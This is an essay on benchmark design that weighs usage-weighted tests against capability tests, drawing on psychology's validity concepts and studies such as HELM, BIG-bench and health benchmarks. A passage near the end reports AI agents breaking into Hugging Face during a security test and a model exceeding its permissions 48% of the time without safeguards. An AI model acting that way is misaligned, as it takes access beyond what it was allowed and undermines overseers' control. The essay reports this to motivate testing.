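# Should language model benchmarks mirror what users ask or test what models can do?

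## What a benchmark samples, and what ecological validity and coverage mean

Language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft letters, explain homework, repair software and prove theorems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and policymakers treat the results as evidence of what models can do. Benchmark builders can take tasks from records of what people already ask models to do, but these may miss much of what a model can do. They can also start from a list of abilities that models might have but few users call on, in which case the benchmark may measure things nobody needs.

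*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon", which is what somebody wants to know about. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that people want to know whether a system can do mathematics, but researchers mostly report the score as if it were that ability.

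A benchmark's construct validity is how well its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl set it out in 1955 for traits such as personality that no one can observe directly. Bean and colleagues note that a model that does well on the AIME, a mathematics competition, may still stumble over large numbers, because the competition forbids calculators and its examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes models that had trouble with tasks in invented languages, although one of them had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The paper blames weak construct validity in at least some of the established tests. It rejects the other explanation, that the invented-language tasks require a different ability, because it counts abstraction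 from meaning as a necessary part of much of what people call reasoning. Readers who define reasoning differently need not accept that argument.

### The score as a weighted average

Suppose a benchmark's tasks fall into types. Then its overall score is

score = sum over task types of (weight of the type × success rate on the type)

with weights that add up to 100%. Many benchmarks simply average over all their questions and mention no weights, but the weights are there all the same: a type that supplies 300 of 1,000 questions has a weight of 30%. A type with no questions has a weight of zero. The dispute over what benchmarks should contain is therefore a dispute over these weights, and over which types get in at all.

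One option is to weight each type of request by its share of real requests, called its usage weight. Another is to weight all types equally. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this example with invented figures.

| Task type | Share of requests | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Occasional | 18% | 80% | 80% |
| Rare | 2% | 10% | 60% |

Weighted by use, model A scores 0.80 × 95 + 0.18 × 80 + 0.02 × 10 = 90.6, and model B scores 89.2. With equal weights, A scores 61.7 and B scores 77.3. Someone whose requests follow the general mix would get about 14 more successes per thousand requests from A, but someone who sends only the rare kind would succeed six times as often with B.

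The ranking reverses because A is 3 points better on common requests and B is 50 points better on rare ones, while the two models tie on the occasional type. A stays ahead as long as the common type has at least 17 times the weight of the rare type (50 divided by 3, rounded up). Here the ratio is 40. But if the occasional type keeps its 18% and the rare type grows from 2% of requests to about 4.6%, the models tie, and past that point B wins on usage too. A usage-weighted ranking can therefore depend on a small share of requests, even without the sampling error of a short test.

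Coverage is the share of a stated list of task types or skills for which a benchmark has at least one task. If the benchmark in the example left out the rare type, its coverage would be two out of three, even though those two types account for 98% of requests. Model A would then lead by 92.2 to 89.8, and the benchmark would no longer measure the largest difference between the models.

In practice, builders often choose weights on neither principle. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some, so the weights in many of these tests must depend on which data somebody had already collected. Only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined space of tasks for any of their items. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English,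 and 28.5% consisted entirely of tasks that researchers had constructed. The review stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice.

### Brunswik's two ideas

People who want tests to resemble real use often ask for "ecological validity". The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the 1940s for something much narrower. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, illustrate his meaning with a person guessing a stranger's age. The observer cannot see age directly and must rely on cues such as hair, skin, posture and clothes. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with age, which might be high for skin and low for a coat. Brunswik used the term for this relation between a cue and what it indicates, not for a quality of an experiment.

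Brunswik did complain that experiments distorted such correlations. In the rat studies of his day, the food was always on the right, or always behind the black door, so the cue predicted the food perfectly. Outside the laboratory, a cue is usually right only some of the time. His remedy was a second idea, representative design, in which the experimenter first states the population of situations to which the result should apply and then samples from it, much as a pollster samples voters.

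Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, retells Brunswik's charge that psychologists applied a double standard to sampling. To study how well people judge character, they would recruit from 50 to several hundred participants because they wanted a reliable result about people in general. But too often they showed those participants only one person to judge, and still drew conclusions about how people judge others in general. Hammond argues that researchers may generalize only to the circumstances their study sampled. Experimentalists replied that nobody can sample situations, which he thought technology was making less true every year. They also replied that a laboratory experiment exists to test a hypothesis and need not generalize beyond the laboratory, and he saw an impasse on that point.

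The same criticism applies to benchmarks. However many questions a benchmark has, its score supports a claim only about the population of tasks from which they came. Representative design requires a stated population, but that population doesn't have to be everyday use. It could be last month's chatbot requests or the open problems in a branch of mathematics. Brunswik would have accepted a random sample of either, but he would have objected to using a score on one to support a claim about the other.

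### The looser sense, and what is wrong with it

Later psychologists merged the two ideas, and "ecologically valid" came to mean roughly "like the real world". Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, object that researchers who use the term this way seldom define it or give criteria for it, so one can call an experiment ecologically valid while another dismisses it. They trace the dispute to the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not behave naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything unsuitable about them.

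Complexity is no better a measure. Vision scientists use a blurred striped patch as a stimulus because they can describe it with mathematical precision. The patch may seem simpler than a photograph of zebras to the scientist, but Holleman and colleagues argue that simplicity depends on who is looking and for what purpose. They advise researchers to drop the term "real-world" and name the context instead. For example, one study of where people look during "real-world interaction" had pairs of participants bake a cake. Holleman and colleagues would rather call its subject cake-baking attention, which could be compared with attention in waiting rooms or at shared meals.

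Some writers accept the change in meaning. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, defends both senses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that ideas inevitably evolve, but warns against treating the term as a box to tick in one's own work or using it to attack other people's. These replies justify keeping the term, but they do little about its vagueness, which is the more serious problem for anyone choosing tasks because no one can draw a sample from "the real world".

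In writing on language models, ecological validity is usually meant loosely, as how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble those of real use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, calls GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, a step toward "more ecologically valid tasks". That description names a context but leaves open how workers actually interact with these systems in messy, open-ended conditions, a question the paper goes on to raise.

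### Resembling life and predicting life

Clinical psychologists, who have to decide whether a patient can live alone or hold a job, split the loose sense of ecological validity in two. The first part, verisimilitude, is how closely a test resembles the demands of everyday life, which is a matter of judgement. The second, often called veridicality, is how well the score predicts how someone does in everyday life. Measuring it requires data, normally a correlation between test scores and some record of how people fare.

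A test can predict how people function in daily life without much resembling it, or the reverse. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* (Horan, Moore and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which patients sort cards showing coloured geometric shapes, with the Multiple Errands Test, in which they go round a real shopping centre, buying things and collecting information while following a set of rules. Traditional tests like card sorting bear almost no resemblance to daily life, yet in schizophrenia their scores generally correlate at 0.20 to 0.30 with how patients function. These correlations are weak, though not zero (a correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation). The lifelike tests often add some predictive power, but Horan and colleagues stress that greater resemblance does not guarantee it.

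Researchers don't always check whether a lifelike test predicts how people function. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) examined 32 articles whose results supposedly showed that a new, lifelike test of planning and self-control was ecologically valid. Only 19 of them based the claim on such predictions. The rest relied on other evidence, such as participants' feedback or correlations with other measures. Most of the 19 had small samples and used rating scales to judge behaviour.

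Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, argued that lifelike methods can get in the way. Some early studies of memory and emotion asked people to recall a Christmas vacation and found that they remembered pleasant events better than unpleasant ones. Laboratory studies with invented material tended to find that people remembered both pleasant and unpleasant material better than neutral material. The vacation studies were more lifelike, but people may go over happy memories more often, and that repetition, rather than pleasantness itself, could explain the result. Banaji and Crowder value generalizable results more than lifelike methods. Their argument is strongest for research that seeks general principles. A hospital choosing a model to summarize its own records needs to predict performance in one setting, so a test on similar records suits it better.

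The same distinction applies to benchmarks. A test made up entirely of real users' messages would still rank the wrong model first if its scoring rule favoured long answers when most of those users wanted short ones. A set of abstract puzzles that no user would send might rank models in the same order as their helpfulness to users. Settling either case requires evidence about how the models perform in use, because inspecting the test isn't enough.

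### Three meanings of "comprehensive"

The usual alternative to a test that mirrors use is a "comprehensive" one, a word that can mean broad, hard or thorough.

Breadth is coverage of many task types, and it can only be measured against a list. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to display everything in the world. Some of its rooms are oddly specific, like the Carrot Room, and others are vague. The last door, labeled "Everything Else," opens onto the street. They argue that any benchmark is finite and specific, so none can represent general ability. This argument defeats the claim to have covered everything, but not the more modest claim to have covered 40 of the 50 skills on a published list.

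A benchmark could cover hundreds of task types and still be easy throughout. It would then soon reach saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Kearns mentions researchers who worry that difficult tasks are running out. The obvious response is to look for tasks at the frontier, the hardest that the best current models can do given enough resources. These tasks may be common in use, and some rare tasks are easy for a model, such as writing a bus timetable in rhyming couplets.

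The remaining sense concerns elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Phuong and others in which repeated trials showed that the model produced its highest-scoring answers only with low probability. The model could solve the tasks, but was unlikely to do so on any given try.

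So the success rates in the formula are not fixed properties of a model either. Take model A's 10% on the rare type. If A always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, more attempts don't help. If A instead has an independent 10% chance on each attempt at any task, ten attempts produce at least one correct answer 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is better than B's 60% on a single try. A user who asks once and accepts the answer still gets the 10%. To get the 65%, a user must be able to pay for ten attempts and tell which answer is right.

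## The case for tests that mirror what users ask

The argument for mirroring use rests on three claims. Most people who compare models want to know how well the models do ordinary jobs, such as rewording an email or fixing a script. Developers work to raise whichever scores the field watches. Real requests arrive half-finished, with context missing, whereas exam questions contain everything needed to answer them. If these claims are right, users learn little from exam-style benchmarks, and such benchmarks lead developers to the wrong improvements. Benchmarks should then sample real requests instead.

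In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Ehud Reiter (2025) writes that "very few people use LLMs to solve math problems" or to answer difficult science questions, yet the best-known benchmarks test these abilities. He exempts software development, where many people use models, though he thinks that even SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix reported bugs in real programs, captures only part of the work. Reiter wants AI to support patients, and he has repeatedly seen models write things that upset them. When a journalist suggested that GPT-4.5's greater emotional sensitivity mattered less because standard benchmarks could not assess it, he called the logic circular, since few people want to build tests of emotional ability, which makes the ability look unimportant, and then even fewer want to build them.

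Reiter gives no figures to support his claim that few people ask about mathematics. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which 77% of ChatGPT queries involved practical guidance, information seeking or writing. That is consistent with his claim, but the categories are broad, and a student's request for help with a physics problem could easily count as practical guidance. Usage figures also don't show why people chose the model they use. Someone may send twenty requests a week that any model could handle, but choose a model for how well it handles one harder request.

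### Whether scores steer anyone

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. Scores affected development. One researcher at a company described colleagues working late to find out why a score had dropped before a release. A research engineer said a bad enough result could end a project, and the leader of an AI team said an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published.

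Scores mattered less when people were deciding whether to use a model. A poor result could rule a model out, but product and policy staff seldom thought a good one was enough. A software developer said that he had never seen a launch depend on a benchmark, and that to find the best model for a task "you basically just need to test it for that task". Several interviewees were building tests of their own.

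The researchers interviewed only nineteen people, whom they found largely through their own networks and social media, so the study can't show how common these habits are. The interviews also support only half of the premise. If experienced users already discount public scores, those scores mislead them less than one might fear, and Reiter himself expects individuals to choose models by their own requirements. Most of the harm would then come from the scores' effect on developers. The interviews show that developers react to scores, but not that mathematics benchmarks drew effort away from something users wanted more.

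### Where real requests differ from test questions

*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) introduced the argument to language research. The paper predates the current chatbots and concerns programs that would search a database, book a table or direct a household robot in response to plain language.

Questions written for a benchmark can differ sharply from those users ask, as two datasets of questions about photographs show. The VQA dataset's stated motives included helping visually impaired people, but its more than 750,000 questions came from sighted crowd workers. Their instructions were to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any human could answer easily. A later project, VizWiz, collected photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21%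 required the system to read text in the picture. Many had no answer because the photograph was blurred or showed the wrong thing. Models built for VQA's kind of question struggled with the VizWiz questions, especially those that required reading.

De Vries and colleagues propose a procedure in four steps:

1. Find a group of people who would benefit from doing some task through language, and for whom the new system would improve on the tools they have.
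2. Record members of that group doing the task with a "wizard", a person who plays the part of the unbuilt system and turns their requests into database queries or other actions.
3. Train a model on the recordings.
4. Let people from the same group use the model, and compare their satisfaction with what they get from a traditional interface or a competing model.

De Vries and colleagues name five ways in which benchmarks depart from real use: computer-generated language, artificial tasks, stand-ins for the real users, scripts that prime what people say, and interfaces that allow only one question. For Spider, a test of database queries, 11 computer science students wrote questions to cover a range of query patterns, though none of them wanted to know the answers. In MultiWOZ, a collection of booking conversations, people worked from a script, and one of them copied its clumsy wording by asking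 for a place to stay that "should be in a type of hotel". Allowing only one question is a problem because people rarely stop at one. In a small set of database conversations that de Vries and colleagues cite, 36% of the questions depended on earlier ones to make sense.

All of this evidence dates from 2020 or earlier. De Vries and colleagues note that people adjust their language to the listener, so requests to a current model may be quite different from requests to a person simulating a computer system in 2006. The VizWiz result shows that the older test overstated how well models worked for blind users, but not that it ranked the models in the wrong order, which would matter more to someone choosing between them.

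The procedure begins with a need rather than a log of requests, and the wizard is there to show what people would ask of a system that nobody has built. In that respect it is closer to Brunswik's representative design than to a sample of last month's chats. De Vries and colleagues also accept artificial tasks for trying out new ideas, and object mainly to chasing small gains on them. Because realistic data is expensive, they suggest starting with small realistic test sets and training on whatever data is available.

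### Tests of one defined use

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, go further and ask the field to stop using general scores to decide whether to deploy a model. They want a separate profession of "model metrology", named after the science of measurement, to build tests for particular uses. They illustrate the idea with the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish and solves certain feeding puzzles faster than chimpanzees do. A robot doing the wrasse's job would need to treat the fish it regularly cleans well, but would not need to do grade-school mathematics.

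They ask for tests with three properties. A test should be constrained, meaning that experts in the field can state the limits a good system must stay within. It should be dynamic, generating new cases so that models can't memorize the answers. And it should be "plug-and-play", so that customers can run it with their own models and rules.

Saxon and colleagues illustrate the idea with Air Canada, which a Canadian court held liable after its customer service chatbot promised a bereavement discount that company policy did not allow. A developer could have written out the policy and had a second language model play difficult customers, such as a mischievous child, a panicked stranded traveller, or someone trying to get a large discount. A program would then check each reply against the written rules. They argue that no general benchmark would have predicted the failure. However, they only presume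 that the chatbot ran on a GPT model, so the case does not prove their argument.

Building a separate test for each use differs from weighting tasks by their share of all requests. An airline learns little from an average over everybody's emails, homework and code, even if the average is accurate. But separate tests provide no common basis for comparing models, and there are too many uses for researchers to cover. Saxon and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and hope that customers will eventually generate their own tests with standard tools. They also concede that models could learn to exploit quirks in the simulated customers, which would make even dynamic tests less useful over time.

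### Six capabilities from a survey and four million prompts

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, tried to find out what people generally use models for and whether any benchmark tests it. They started from a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. Its researchers had picked six typical tasks for each occupation, 66 in all, and judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time each task took without loss of quality. Miller and Tang took the tasks with large expected time savings (they give the number as 21 in one place and 32 in another), independently sorted them by theme, and agreed on six capabilities through discussion.

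GPT-3.5 produced the ratings, with human checks. The six categories are therefore based on a forecast of where ChatGPT would save time, not on what Danish workers said they asked it.

Miller and Tang next turned to actual requests, using data in which Anthropic had matched more than four million prompts to its Claude chatbot with tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Of 35,014 tasks, the top 100 accounted for just over half of all prompts and the top 500 for just under 80%. Miller and Tang assigned each of the top 100 to one or more capabilities, and wrote an example prompt for each pairing to check that the match was plausible. They then added up the prompts for each capability.

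The benchmarks that seven AI companies cited when releasing models covered only technical assistance, information retrieval and summarization. A wider search found two tests of generation, but no widely used tests of reviewing work or structuring data.

| Capability | Example | Share of prompts in the top 100 tasks | Benchmark judged closest to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Write optimized code | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
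| Reviewing work | Check an email for tone | 58.9% | None |
| Generation | Draft a bakery's "About Us" page | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena, creative writing |
| Information retrieval | Find the current price of mangoes | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarization | Condense an author's argument | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Data structuring | Convert references to another style | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to 187% because one task can involve several capabilities. They also cover only the top 100 tasks, which make up about half of all prompts. The 65.1% for technical assistance is therefore about a third of total use, plus any technical assistance in the other half.

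Miller and Tang judged each benchmark on coherence (whether its format resembles a normal exchange), accuracy, clarity, relevance and efficiency (the time or effort a user saves). Hardly any benchmark measured efficiency, although saving time is a main reason to use these tools at work. They also compared models on the four capabilities that had tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 did best overall, but that result is from May 2025 and is of little use for judging current models. For summarization they used scores from the FACTS Grounding benchmark, even though they had argued that MRCR was the better test.

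Their most striking finding is that 58.9% of this use involves reviewing work, which has no benchmark. This finding depends heavily on how they coded the tasks, which the two of them did themselves. They describe reviewing as proofreading, adjusting tone and commenting on structure, but they also counted modifying software to correct errors as both reviewing and technical assistance. An unknown part of the 58.9% is therefore debugging, which SWE-bench tests directly. There is probably a real gap in benchmarks for reviewing prose, but we can't tell from these figures how large it is.

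The prompts also come from one company's chatbot, and Miller and Tang acknowledge that programmers are overrepresented. They cite a survey in which technical staff made up only 12% of employees who use AI at work. They suspect that programmers send more prompts because they go back and forth with the model, but say this needs study. For 12% of users to send 65% of the prompts, each would have to send about 14 times as many as each of the other users. A benchmark meant to reflect "real use" would then be mostly about code if it gave each request equal weight, but not if it gave each user equal weight.

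### Health and journalism

It is easier to say what a test should contain when it covers a single field. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer queries from six public health benchmarks. A language model labelled most of the queries, and two physicians checked a sample of 80 and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

They report four blind spots. Only 4.6% of the queries explicitly concerned people over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. Managing chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of queries and prevention for 2.7%, compared with 39% and 23% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of queries, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7%. Of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts, only 9 came from the newer benchmarks,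 which include the simulated chatbot conversations, and most of the rest were forum posts.

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. A 70-year-old who doesn't mention her age would presumably count as a standard adult. The 18,707 queries also include 3,271 prompts that researchers generated from fitness and sleep case studies, and none of these prompts count as chronic care. Leaving them out raises the chronic disease share from 5.5% to 6.7%, still far below 39%.

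A more serious problem is that the study compares the benchmarks with visits to doctors, and people may ask a chatbot about different things. Three of the six benchmarks consist of search queries or forum posts, so part of the comparison is between real questions and real appointments. Rajkomar and colleagues, all employees of Apple, accept that the two settings are not directly equivalent. They also don't claim that models do worse on the missing topics, only that nobody can tell from these tests.

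Their strongest example, the suicidal user, doesn't really support mirroring. If such crises came up in one health conversation in a thousand, a representative sample of 5,000 would contain about five, too few to learn much from. The reason to include more is that a bad answer could lead to a death. A health benchmark can weight questions by need or danger, just as a work benchmark can weight them by employment, but then it no longer mirrors what users ask.

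For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) spent a day with 23 journalism practitioners discussing how to test models on six newsroom uses, including summarizing and fact-checking. The participants found it hard to agree on general measures. Length and engagement matter in a summary meant for readers, but a reporter using a summary for research cares more about bias and whether it names its sources. Some participants wanted a standard benchmark for the industry, but many preferred a "cookbook" that would help each newsroom write its own tests.

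Li and colleagues built a prototype of the cookbook from three published investigations whose data reporters had already checked by hand, including one into banned goods on Amazon. They had also asked participants for internal material. Several were willing to share it for research, but no organization would release it for a public benchmark. Newsrooms worry about privacy and about AI companies training on anything made public. The most realistic tests may therefore be private, which means they can help a newsroom choose a model but can't be used for public comparison.

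### Whether common requests are too easy

The main objection to mirroring what users ask is that most requests are easy, so strong models will all do well on them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested models that can run on a well-equipped personal computer. The best model succeeded on 88.9% of real ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of a set of reasoning questions. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A chat answer passed if a model judge rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, while a reasoning answer had to match the known solution. Still, if a model on a personal computer passes about nine times in ten, stronger models can't score much higher.

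Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give the objection a mathematical form. They treat a score as a weighted average, as in the earlier formula, but over levels of difficulty from 0 to 1 instead of task types. A mostly easy benchmark can then hide a wide gap on hard questions, and they prove a limit on the error:

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the intended mix| ≤ L × W

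L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. W is the average distance questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the intended one. If L is 0.5 and W is 0.2, the gap on the benchmark can differ from the gap on the intended mix by at most 10 percentage points.

However, the error depends on how far a test's mix is from the intended mix, in either direction, so the result doesn't favour hard tests. Sun and colleagues say that the mix should follow the intended use where people know it. If most of someone's requests are easy, a near tie between models is the correct answer, and it is useful because it means that the cheaper model will do. Saad-Falcon and colleagues similarly propose sending easy queries to small local models.

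A larger sample can also detect smaller differences. In the earlier example, the scores of models A and B were 1.4 points apart when weighted by use. If each model answered its own random sample, separating them at the usual 95% level would take about 3,600 questions per model. Ten questions of the rare type, where B leads by 50 points, would usually be enough to show which model is better at that type. Logs can supply thousands of requests, but someone still has to grade the answers.

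Real work can also be very hard, so realistic tests need not be easy. *Terminal-Bench* tests agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, on command-line jobs. According to *Good Benchmarks* (2026), most of the benchmark's first tasks were things one of its creators had once had to do at work, and some were extremely difficult. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) advises rejecting anything an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, and adds that many tasks that seemed reasonable for an earlier version would now be too easy. Tasks chosen this way come from real work but no longer reflect how often each kind of work comes up.

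Choosing tasks for difficulty can also make the requests less realistic. *Good Benchmarks* describes task authors who start with a prompt that works and delete words until the model fails. Such tasks often become trivial once someone states what the author wanted. Users also leave out details, and a good assistant should handle that, but users don't do it to make the model fail.

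## The case for testing what users do not yet ask

Logs of user requests contain only what people thought worth asking of the models they already had. Some benchmark builders test for abilities that don't appear in these logs. They argue that models can gain an ability before anyone thinks to request it, and that a few users can do great good or harm with an ability that hardly anyone else needs. Institutions need time to prepare for such abilities. Developers may also want to test a new model before release, when it has no users whose requests they could sample.

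### Abilities that arrive before the requests

In October 2026 OpenAI announced 372 results on unsolved questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each either a solution or a large step towards one. The results came from a model it had not released, and according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. They required a strong enough model and someone to pose the problems. But a sample of ordinary requests from the year before would probably have contained few research problems like these, because people rarely keep asking for things they expect a model to get wrong. This reluctance is one reason for capability overhang, the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them.

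Most of what nobody asks for, though, is unwanted. The list of possible abilities is endless, and users would learn very little from a test of abilities picked at random. But mathematicians did want open problems solved, and had worked on many of them for years without AI. Benchmark builders can look for unmet demand of this kind, much as de Vries and colleagues start from a group of people with a need. To find abilities that nobody foresaw, builders can only cover many kinds of task and hope to come across something, which is a weak argument for any particular test.

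### Few users, large effects

According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, while working with internal Claude models. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. A benchmark weighted by use would give one person's work with a model almost no weight.

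Weighting requests by their consequences gives very different results from weighting them by frequency. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary request is worth $1 to the person who sends it, and that one request in ten million helps somebody do $50 million of damage. Ten million requests then produce about $10 million of benefit and $50 million of harm. The harmful type makes up 0.00001% of requests but five sixths of the total benefit and harm.

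Nobody knows how large the damage would be, and critics can fairly object that a builder who chooses the figure could justify testing almost anything. But even a rough estimate can support the argument. If $50 million is fifty times too high, the harmful type still accounts for about 9% of what is at stake, or about 900,000 times its share of requests. The argument is weaker when nobody knows whether such requests could succeed at all, because the builder then has to guess that probability too.

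In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to economic value. They think benchmarks shouldn't choose subjects by share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI affects some industries far more than others and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. They recommend this selection for tracking the most advanced models, not for choosing an office assistant. Others will dispute their judgement that trading matters more than government.

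Some behaviour matters even though no user requests it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A log of user requests could show such behaviour only after it had happened to someone.

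### Warning time

Governments and companies often need months or years to change their rules or replace their software. If testers measure only common requests, these institutions will learn of an ability only once it is common. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for testing what models can do under favourable conditions. An ability that now takes a large budget and a patient operator may soon be widespread, and finding it early gives institutions time to prepare.

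Some of these warnings will be false alarms. An ability that costs thousands of dollars to demonstrate might stay expensive, and officials who have repeatedly prepared for things that never happened may ignore the next warning.

The cost of solving problems with AI has fallen quickly, at least in research mathematics. In First Proof (2026), expert reviewers grade AI solutions to research problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems for $36 in the October round, while OpenAI's model in the previous round solved 5 for $117. A more elaborate system, ProofCouncil, solved 9 for $1,888, compared with 7 for $3,200 in the previous round. The comparison is rough because the problems change from round to round.

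### Models without users

Before release, developers can also replay requests that people sent to an earlier model, or have their own staff try the new one. Both are sensible, and the old requests will show whether the new model has become worse at familiar work. But people wrote those requests with the earlier model in mind, after they had stopped asking for what it couldn't do and had learned to break large jobs into pieces it could manage.

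A developer's staff are users of a sort, as Alpöge's proof shows, but they are few and unusually expert, so their questions are a poor guide to what millions of other users will try. To learn about an ability that neither group has used, a developer must look for it deliberately.

### Breadth: HELM and BIG-bench

A benchmark can cover requests that users do not yet make by listing many kinds of task and testing them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of this kind, HELM, in November of that year. ChatGPT appeared the same month, so there was not yet a public record of mass chatbot use to sample.

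"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) starts with a list of scenarios that could be tested. Each scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions about books in English. HELM uses 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covers 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and measurement. It also includes 26 narrower scenarios on subjects including reasoning, memorized text and disinformation.

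The most useful result was a common basis for comparison. Previously, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the original papers on two major models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, shared no datasets. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that average to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

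The extra measurements also revealed weaknesses that accuracy alone would not have shown. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% when the researchers altered the text, for example by adding typos. Users often make typos, so a test drawn from real requests might also have revealed this drop.

Even careful benchmark designers can list only what they can imagine at the time. HELM's core covers user-facing tasks such as summarization, so much of it tests what people do ask. Liang and colleagues also published a list of what they had missed, including languages other than English and a measure of trustworthiness. But their framework treats a model as something that takes in text and returns text, which leaves out the agents that came later.

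For BIG-bench, also from 2022, many researchers devised more than 200 tasks to explore what language models could and couldn't do. As *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains, another group then picked 23 difficult tasks from the set to form BIG-Bench Hard. They dropped any task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, along with tasks that had too few examples or no human scores.

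By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that some of the tasks were easier than they looked. Eight of the 23 offered only two possible answers, so a model could get half the questions in those tasks right by guessing. In a task about recognizing shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle.

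Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones and kept revising each until two Google models scored below 70%. In one task, a model had to decide whether a logical expression was true. Making the expressions longer had no effect, because the model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. The researchers then put statements in ordinary language inside the expressions, so the code alone no longer worked. Another task was to sort words by an alphabet with r and p swapped. Hardly any user would ask for that, but it shows whether a model can apply a rule it has just learned.

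### Difficulty: expert questions

Specialists in many subjects wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (2025), and its organizers kept those that the leading models of the day failed. The low scores at launch were therefore partly a result of this selection. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will fail about 70, and if the organizers keep those and ask them again, it will get about 21 right even though it hasn't improved. Kapoor and colleagues still listed the exam among the unsaturated benchmarks in May 2026.

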